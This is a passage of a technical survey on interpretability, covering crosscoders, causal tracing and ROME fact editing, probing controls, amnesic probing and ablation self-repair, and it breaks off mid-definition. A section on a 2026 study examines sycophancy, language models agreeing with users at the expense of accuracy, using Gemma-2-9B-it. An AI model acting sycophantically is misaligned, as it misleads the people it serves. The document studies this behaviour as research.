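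They also tested the features' effects in one of Zhou's hybrids, which feeds the base model's state into the chat model's late layers. They added chosen chat features to the state and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. For the first nine tokens of a response, the more chat-specific half of a set of BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their vectors didn't identify the ones that closed more of the gap.

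*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK for this reason. But a method that avoids false differences can still miss real ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that training to reconstruct both models favours features they share. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which recovered more of the features exclusive to one model in artificial data but usually produced more false positives. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that a variant that groups dimensions into blocks often put a feature found only in one model into the same block as a feature found only in the other.

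Small changes from fine-tuning on a narrow topic are especially easy to miss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a training term for the difference between the two models' states. They found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten of their test models, while the older crosscoders they tried did so in at most six. When they compared two identical models, no feature stood out as exclusive to one.

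A crosscoder's list of features is evidence that two models differ at the layer it was trained on, but a chat-only feature in a middle layer could have originated in that layer or any earlier one. Adding or removing the feature can provide evidence that it affects the model's output. In one experiment with a model fine-tuned on false baking advice, Kassem and colleagues added a feature's vector to the base model's hidden states, and the base model began to agree that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's later layers could already turn that direction into the false answer without fine-tuning.

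## Factual recall in GPT models: where a fact can be restored and where it can be edited

Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a GPT model usually continues with "Seattle". The model learned this in training, so its weights must contain the fact in some form. If researchers knew which layer stored a false or outdated fact, they might be able to correct it by changing only that layer.

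In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching they call causal tracing to look for the layer involved in recalling a fact, then edited facts near the location it identified. Their models are now small and old, but later work on the question still starts from these experiments.

### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing is a kind of denoising in which the damage is random noise on the subject of the sentence, here "The Space Needle". It takes three steps:

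1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, so the model loses most of its information about the subject.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the clean state of one token at one layer and recompute everything after it. Do this for every token and every layer.

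Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for this prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The recovery at a given place is the probability of "Seattle" after restoring the clean state there, minus the 0.1%.

### Where restoration worked in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of that drop they could recover.

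| What they restored | Token | Recovery in points | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last of the subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, around layer 17 | Last of the subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

Restoring the last token of the prompt in late layers works, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that token. The discovery was that restoring the last token of the subject also has an effect in the middle layers, well before the model produces its answer.

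Restoring the clean state at layer 15 also restores the work of earlier layers, so the peak there doesn't mean that layer 15 itself recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried restoring only what the attention or feed-forward steps add to the residual stream. Restoring a single layer's step had almost no effect, so they restored the steps of ten neighbouring layers at a time. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this method can't single out one layer.

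The best place to restore also varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of feed-forward outputs for each prompt, the probability averaged 23.6%, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed place. Some of that gain comes from picking the highest of many values, but individual traces also differ. For example, the important token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

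### Freezing the later feed-forward steps

A clean state in an early layer might already contain "Seattle", which later layers only carry along, or it might contain only the identity of the building, which feed-forward steps in later layers use to look up the city. Restoring the state produces the same recovery in both cases.

To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues saved the feed-forward outputs at the subject token from the noisy run. They then restored a clean state at that token as before, but held the later feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Any recovery that remained must have come by a route that avoids those later feed-forward steps.

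A made-up three-layer network shows what this adds. Its hidden state has two numbers, one for the building and one for the city. The clean run starts at (1, 0) and the noisy run at (0, 0). Layer 2's feed-forward step copies the first number into the second, layers 1 and 3 change nothing, and the output is the second number.

| Clean state restored | Output | Output with later feed-forward steps frozen |
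|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary restoration works equally well everywhere, so it doesn't show that layer 2 does the lookup. With the later steps frozen, restoring the state after layer 1 no longer helps but restoring it after layer 2 still does, so the answer must have formed at layer 2.

GPT-2 XL showed a more gradual version of this pattern. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect when the feed-forward steps were frozen, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention produced no such transition. This is better evidence than the restoration peak that the middle layers contribute, because it separates what a state already contains from what later steps compute from it.

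The test still doesn't identify a single layer, because it freezes all the later feed-forward steps at once. The frozen outputs are also computed from a noisy subject, so besides removing support for the right answer, they could push the model towards a wrong one. That would make the feed-forward steps look more important than they are.

The test is less suited to attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models. They froze either kind of step in the layers where restoring it had the most concentrated effect, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared.

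| Model | Loss from freezing attention | Loss from freezing feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the last two models, but restoring their early attention outputs had a large effect. Setting early attention outputs to zero at the last subject token also sharply reduced the share of plausible answers among the model's top 50 predictions. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a frozen attention step through other paths.

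A simpler reason may be that a feed-forward step reads only the restored token, whereas attention also reads the subject's other tokens, which are still noisy. If the experimenter restores the state of "Needle" in an early layer, attention at that token can also read "Space", but the state of "Space" is still noisy whether or not the attention output is frozen. Freezing that output would then change little, even if attention was essential in the clean run. The same problem weakens Meng and colleagues' negative result for attention.

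### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues next tried to change facts in the weights, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward step, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the step's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle". To move the building to Paris, ROME first searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

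$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*} .$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps the change small for those keys.

They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the feed-forward effect found by tracing, and tested the method on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the test. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the old one in almost every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

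Meng and colleagues also tried editing at other layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, much as the tracing results had indicated. They took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They used 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the recovery from restoring five neighbouring feed-forward outputs, and separately edited the fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

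$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}} .$$

Editing methods are usually applied to layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J. Many facts had their strongest traces outside those layers, but edits within them still succeeded. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's recovery and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

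In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing didn't do much better on harder tests. For paraphrased prompts, the choice of edit layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing result raised this to 30.3%.

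Perhaps inserting a false answer was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give it when the subject was noisy, which is closest to what tracing does. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Some of the results for the rewrite score were:

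| Edit and method | $R^2$, layer only | $R^2$, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer, ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false answer, MEMIT | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| Erase the true answer, ROME | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the true answer, ROME | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Force the true answer from a noisy subject, fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

The last row shows the largest gain they found for this score, 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, and a method that sets clean outputs to zero instead of restoring noisy ones.

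### From restoring to storing to editing

The reasoning that leads from a trace to an edit has three statements:

1. Restoring the clean state at layer $L$ brings back the fact.
2. Therefore layer $L$ stores the fact.
3. Therefore layer $L$ is the best layer to edit.

The first is a claim about an effect, and causal tracing tests it directly. Inferring where a fact is stored from that effect is risky, because the information may have come from an earlier layer. The severed test reduces this risk for the feed-forward steps as a group, but doesn't show which of them holds a given fact.

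Even if layer $L$ stores a fact, another layer may be better to edit. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what others have added. Suppose that when the model is asked where the Space Needle is, layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 15 add 8 to the score for "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", although layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle before the edit and the old fact is still in place. Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their results.

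Hase and colleagues find the explanation somewhat puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does serious damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that exchanging layers changes behaviour very little, and conjecture from it that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. If they are right, edits should work at many middle layers whatever the trace shows. Hase and colleagues' results are compatible with that conjecture, but they cast doubt on using a successful edit to confirm where a fact was stored.

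The reverse inference, from where a fact can be edited to where it is stored, is also weak. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a rank-one edit is roughly equivalent to changing the activations along a single direction. It reports directions that strongly pushed a model towards a false answer, but only through a component that normally has no effect on the output. Removing that component, or patching the whole feed-forward activation instead, eliminated the effect. According to the paper, such directions, and therefore successful rank-one edits, are likely to exist in many feed-forward layers that have no role in recalling the fact.

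The misspelling experiments had a similar result. Adapters helped little, even in layers where restoring the clean state worked well.

### Replies in defence of localization

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing can still show where the hidden states carry information about a fact, even though it doesn't show where to change the weights. Tracing also pointed to the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They note, though, that this evidence also comes from averages, and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

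In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue instead that localization can help if researchers look for the mechanism that retrieves a fact rather than the parts with the largest effect on the output. (This is Phillip Guo, not the Guo cited in the quantization section.) They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and one of their datasets paired 1,567 athletes with their sports.

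To find the retrieval mechanism, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between about layers 2 and 8, so they chose the feed-forward steps there as the "fact lookup" layers. (The next section discusses how far a probe can support such a conclusion.) CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used patching in two stages, first to find the parts that directly affect the output, and then to find the feed-forward steps that affect it through those parts.

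In one experiment, they trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, updating only the chosen parts. They then asked the models for each athlete's sport, both in the format used in training and as a four-option multiple-choice question.

| Parts they retrained | Still correct, original format | Still correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
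| Found by attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The difference is clearest with attribution patching. The models seemed to have forgotten everything in the original format, but they still chose the right sport on most multiple-choice questions. The comparison with causal tracing is less clear because the training based on it hadn't fully worked even in the original format.

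Guo and colleagues suggest that causal tracing tends to select later parts of the model that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Changing those parts leaves the fact available to prompts in other formats. In a separate test, they replaced individual athletes' sports with false ones. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This resembles the invented example in which layer 15 overrides the others.

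They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested whether the other half came back. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But edits to the whole model, or even to random parts of it, gave results competitive with edits to the lookup layers. In the table, too, the lookup layers have a much smaller advantage over editing the whole model than over causal tracing. The best evidence that localization itself helped comes from edits that gave individual athletes false sports. These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often when made to the lookup layers than when made to other chosen parts.

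In Guo and colleagues' experiments, most edits did about equally well on prompts in the training format, wherever in the model they were made. The choice of layer mattered when the researchers asked about the fact in another way or tried to bring it back, and those tests are more important for anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. These results therefore contradict Hase and colleagues less directly than they may seem to.

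### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have compared tracing and editing in other kinds of model, with mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models, LLaDA and Dream, that write by filling in masked words instead of always adding the next one. In LLaDA, the traced effect and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traced effect had faded. Three ways of locating facts agreed in both models, so a poor tracing method is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper recommends directly measuring how well edits work at each candidate location.

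*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) gives more support for using tracing to choose where to edit. In a model that takes spoken questions, edits generally worked better at the layers and words where tracing had found larger effects. The best targets were the first word of the subject in encoder layers 27 to 29 for the audio part, and the last word in layers 8, 10 and 12 for the text part. Choe and colleagues also recommend editing attention rather than feed-forward steps in Qwen models, but they base this on restoring and blocking outputs and didn't test any edits.

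The two editing studies compare average effects across layers or words, as Meng and colleagues did. These averages can agree almost perfectly, as in LLaDA, even if tracing a particular fact gives no information about where to edit it. The studies therefore don't contradict Hase and colleagues' main result. Tracing may still narrow the search to a range of layers in some models, but in Dream, other layers work just as well as the traced peak, and an engineer who edits only at the peak could overlook them.

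## Information a probe finds: formed at this layer or carried forward

Guo and colleagues used probes to choose the layers where a language model looks up an athlete's sport. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a network's hidden states. To train one for layer 18, a researcher runs labelled texts through the network, saves that layer's states and fits the classifier to predict the labels from them, keeping the network's weights fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the state's coordinates for each label and choose the label with the highest sum. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

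A probe's high accuracy at layer 18 supports the claim that texts with different labels have systematically different states there. That difference may come from earlier layers, and high accuracy doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it.

### Why accuracy can rise without new information

Suppose a probe's accuracy rises from 60% at layer 17 to 90% at layer 18. It's tempting to conclude that layer 18 worked out the property. But layer 18 computes its output entirely from layer 17's states, so it can't add information about the text. Write $X$ for the text, $Y$ for the property and $H_\ell$ for the states of all tokens after layer $\ell$. Then

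$$I(X;Y) \ge I(H_{17};Y) \ge I(H_{18};Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule is called the data processing inequality. If accuracy rises anyway, either the layer made the information easier to read or it moved the information from another token.

A layer can make information easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose a state holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe gets only three of them right. If the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$, the result is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they aren't, so a linear probe gets every case right.

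In the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", attention can move information about whether the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet". Before any attention step, the state of "cabinet" is the same whether the subject is "key" or "keys", so a probe on that state can only guess. If attention at layer 5 copies the plural from "keys", the probe's accuracy jumps at that layer, although a probe on "keys" could have read the same information from the embedding.

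Mutual information takes no account of how hard something is to read. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does. They instead use $\mathcal{V}$-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. It compares the lowest average prediction loss a probe can reach without the state and with it:

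$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid H).$$

A layer can increase this quantity by making a property easier to read. But the result depends on the probe, since a nonlinear probe could compare $a$ and $b$ itself and would find the label one layer earlier.

Probing within a layer can help separate the two explanations. The feed-forward step works on each token separately, so if probe accuracy rises across that step, the information didn't come from another token. A rise across the attention step could have either explanation.

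This matters for Guo and colleagues' choice of roughly layers 2 to 8. An athlete's name already determines the sport, so the rising probe accuracy in those layers can't mean that the states gained information. Feed-forward steps may have converted the name into a form from which a probe can read the sport, as Guo and colleagues concluded. But attention may also have been gathering the parts of the name at one token, since "Jordan" alone doesn't identify a basketball player. Probing before and after each feed-forward step would help distinguish these explanations.

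### Scoring what each layer adds

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used cumulative probes to allow for information that earlier layers had already made readable. The probe $P_\ell$ reads a weighted sum of the states from the embedding up to layer $\ell$, and learns the weights in training. Adding layer $\ell$ gives a gain of

$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Score}(P_\ell) - \text{Score}(P_{\ell-1}).$$

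If the layer only carries information forward, the gain should be close to zero.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, probes could detect parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. For many tasks, probe performance improved most in layers 1 to 7. Yet probes with access to every layer put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model can resolve easy examples early using shallow cues, while harder ones need more layers.

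The order also varied between sentences. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes at earlier layers of the 12-layer BERT labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organization, the sports team, only after the layers where probes could identify Toronto as what "he" had smoked. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes later studies that found less orderly patterns too. One found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, and another found that some reported layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training.

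Conditional probing addresses a related problem. Suppose the embeddings reveal the part of speech of every unambiguous word, and a deeper layer reveals it only for ambiguous words. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so a probe on the deeper layer alone would do worse, even though that layer supplies exactly what the embeddings lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both the baseline $B$ and the layer's state $h_\ell$, and subtract the performance of a probe that receives only the baseline:

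$$\text{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

One test used ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embeddings. When each layer was probed separately and the embeddings' score was subtracted, the first layer had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings and the second had 0.16. When the probe was conditioned on the embeddings, meaning it received them along with the layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So the information lost by the second layer was mostly information that the embeddings already provided. RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, showed a similar pattern for parts of speech, but conditioning made no difference for names or sentiment.

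Hewitt and colleagues use the embeddings as their baseline, but one could use the previous layer instead:

$$\text{Perf}([h_{\ell-1}; h_\ell]) - \text{Perf}([h_{\ell-1}; 0]).$$

When $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$, a linear probe given both states can recover the layer's update, $\Delta_\ell$, by subtraction. The formula then measures what the probe can decode with the update that it couldn't decode from $h_{\ell-1}$ alone.

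The table below shows both methods with invented accuracies, in percent. It assumes that the cumulative probe can use every earlier layer.

| Layer | This layer alone | With previous layer | Gain over previous | With all earlier layers | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – | 60 | – |
| 1 | 64 | 65 | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 82 | 83 | 19 | 83 | 18 |
| 3 | 76 | 82 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 4 | 86 | 87 | 11 | 88 | 5 |
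| 5 | 88 | 89 | 3 | 89 | 1 |
| 6 | 85 | 88 | 0 | 89 | 0 |

Raw accuracy peaks at layer 5, but most of the information became readable at layer 2. The cumulative gain and the gain over the previous layer differ at layer 4, because layer 3 made the property harder to read and layer 4 only partly reversed this. Layer 4 therefore improves on layer 3 but not on layer 2. The cumulative gain is better for finding where a property first became readable, while the gain over the previous layer is closer to what layer 4 itself did.

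A gain is also hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends reporting both the baseline and a ceiling, which is the performance the full input would support. Layer 5's gain of 3 points is large if the ceiling is 90% and small if it is 100%.

Some newer studies probe a layer's update, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, trained probes on these updates to recognize patterns such as ABBA. They trained on sequences like "cat dog dog cat" and tested on sequences like "oil pig pig oil", with no words in common, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorizing words. Accuracy was highest for updates in the middle layers.

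An update can still repeat what is already in the stream. If the incoming state clearly marks a noun as plural and the layer strengthens that mark, a probe on the update will read "plural" perfectly, but the conditional gain over the incoming state will be zero. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore show which layers write the pattern, but not which layer first makes it readable.

You can also test directly whether a layer carries information forward by training a probe at one layer and using it unchanged at another. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this in models that make predictions from tables of data. Probes worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it, which fits the idea that layers keep earlier features and add new ones. If a probe failed to transfer, the result would be harder to interpret, because a later layer could keep the information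 in different coordinates.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe may also memorize facts that aren't explicit in the network's states. If it can recognize the word "dog" from a state, it can learn from its own training labels that "dog" is a noun.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Dog", for example, might get label 7 in every sentence. The probe can do well only by identifying words and memorizing their labels. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

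| Probe and ELMo layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

On layer 1, the nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but much better at memorizing. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 may do better only because they can identify the words more easily. A small difference in raw accuracy is therefore poor evidence that one layer represents grammar better than another.

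*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task always gives a word the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. Selectivity can therefore warn of memorization, but it doesn't measure how much grammar a layer contains.

The right control depends on what else the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The paper therefore uses one control with a random label for each position and another that shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the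 shuffled control, so they also distinguished successful states from failed ones at the same position.

None of these designs tests whether the network uses the information. That requires an intervention.

### Removing a property from the hidden states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

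The control removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly, with the word it had to predict visible in the input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
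| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, but removing that information didn't reduce word prediction accuracy at all. This is good evidence that information can be readable at a layer without affecting what comes after.

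Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of removal ($p = 0.871$), but the evidence for this broader claim is weak. Raw accuracy is misleading for named entities, because always guessing the most common label is 86% accurate. If we rank the six properties by how much the probe improves on guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. The drops also follow the same order as the number of directions removed, so they may partly reflect how much of the state was lost. Removing grammatical relations took out almost all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states.

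Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. In their version of INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They also tried two more precise methods, which remove only one direction per label. Removing grammatical relations with these lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% or 86.8%, depending on the method, while random removal had almost no effect. So BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall to 7% suggests.

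### Removal at earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and probed later ones. When the word was visible, removing its broad part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered a later probe's accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it from deeper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. When the word was masked, the early layers mattered more. After removal at layer 2, no later probe got above 42% accuracy.

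Where later probes could read the property again, the later layers must have recovered it from information that survived the removal. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the states must have kept the rest in some other form. The experimenters also left BERT's special marker tokens unchanged, and these may have held some of the information.

Removing part-of-speech information affected word prediction in a different pattern from probe accuracy. With the word masked, probes could read its part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information hurt prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12. With the word visible, probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most harm at layer 11, where prediction fell 41 points more than with random removal. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early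 in the network based on where it was readable, not where it affected the output.

A network may use information about phrase boundaries and then merely carry it forward. In the masked test, removing this information hurt performance most in layers 5 to 7, though the loss was small for the starts of phrases. At the last layer, probes still detected the boundaries with 83 to 86% accuracy, but removing the information lowered performance by at most 1.5 points. All of these results depend on INLP, so the effect sizes need the same caution as those at the last layer.

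### A study of sycophancy

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), by Jain, Yost and Abdullah, finds a similar gap between readability and effect in sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it 948 descriptions of social pressure and told it to respond as one of four characters. One character agreed out of warmth, one used flattery to win approval, one agreed to avoid conflict, and one was neutral.

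They saved the last token's state at six layers and subtracted the neutral character's state for the same situation. Then they measured how well the three kinds of sycophancy formed separate groups. To test for effects, they removed the 32 main directions of this difference at one layer and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. With $D$ for the size of that change, the score was

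$$\frac{D_{\text{removed}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{whole layer}} - D_{\text{random}}} .$$

A score of 0 means the removal had no more effect than removing random directions, and a score of 1 means it had as much effect as setting the layer's whole output to zero.

| Layer | Separation | Effect, warmth | Effect, flattery | Effect, conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
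| 18 | 0.365 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 34 | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Separation peaked at layer 18, and the effect of removal peaked four to eight layers later. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model first represents the kind of sycophancy and only later acts on it. They describe the later effect as 80 times larger, but that is true only for warmth. It is about 18 times larger for conflict avoidance and 7 times larger for flattery.

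Probes don't help locate where the distinction formed, because they were already 100% accurate at layer 14, the first layer measured. The four characters also had different written instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had read. Without those instructions, probes at layer 18 still identified the kind of sycophancy from the situation with 96.7% accuracy, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the situations could explain this too.

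The delay between the peaks has other possible explanations. The removal changed only the last token, so later layers could read the character's instructions again from earlier tokens, and more layers remain to do this after a removal at layer 18 than after one at layer 22. Later layers can also compensate for what was removed, as the next section describes. The score is a ratio, so it could rise partly because zeroing the whole layer does less damage at some depths. The removed directions also include a large component that all three kinds of sycophancy share, so the score doesn't measure only what distinguishes them.

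All the effects are also small, at most 6.3% of the effect of zeroing the layer. When Jain and colleagues instead added eight of the directions to neutral runs at layer 18, they recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for flattery on average, with a standard deviation of 34 points. The results for warmth and conflict avoidance were too noisy to be useful. So, at least for flattery, adding a difference at layer 18 can strongly change the output, even though removing it there has almost no effect.

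## Ablated layers and later layers that compensate

Researchers often study a component of a network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward step, by removing it, which they call ablation. They overwrite the component's output, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated input.

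The intact and ablated runs have identical hidden states up to the ablated component and usually different ones after it. Later layers have the same weights in both runs, so any differences there result from the ablation. A later layer can respond to its changed input by writing something that compensates for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. That layer's update may differ greatly between the runs, even though the ablation caused the difference and the changed update brings the output closer to normal.

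### Total, direct and compensatory effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two effects of an ablation. Let $Y$ be the logit of the model's answer, $z$ the component's normal output and $\tilde z$ its replacement. Let $m$ stand for the normal outputs of all the other components. Then

$$\text{TE} = Y(\tilde z) - Y(z), \qquad \text{DE} = Y(\tilde z,\ \text{others held at } m) - Y(z).$$

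The total effect (TE) of ablating a layer is the change in output when later components can respond. The direct effect (DE) is the change when they are held fixed, so the ablation can affect the output only along the residual stream.

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each component makes its own contribution $c_j$ to the logit. The compensatory effect (CE) adds up how the contributions of later components change:

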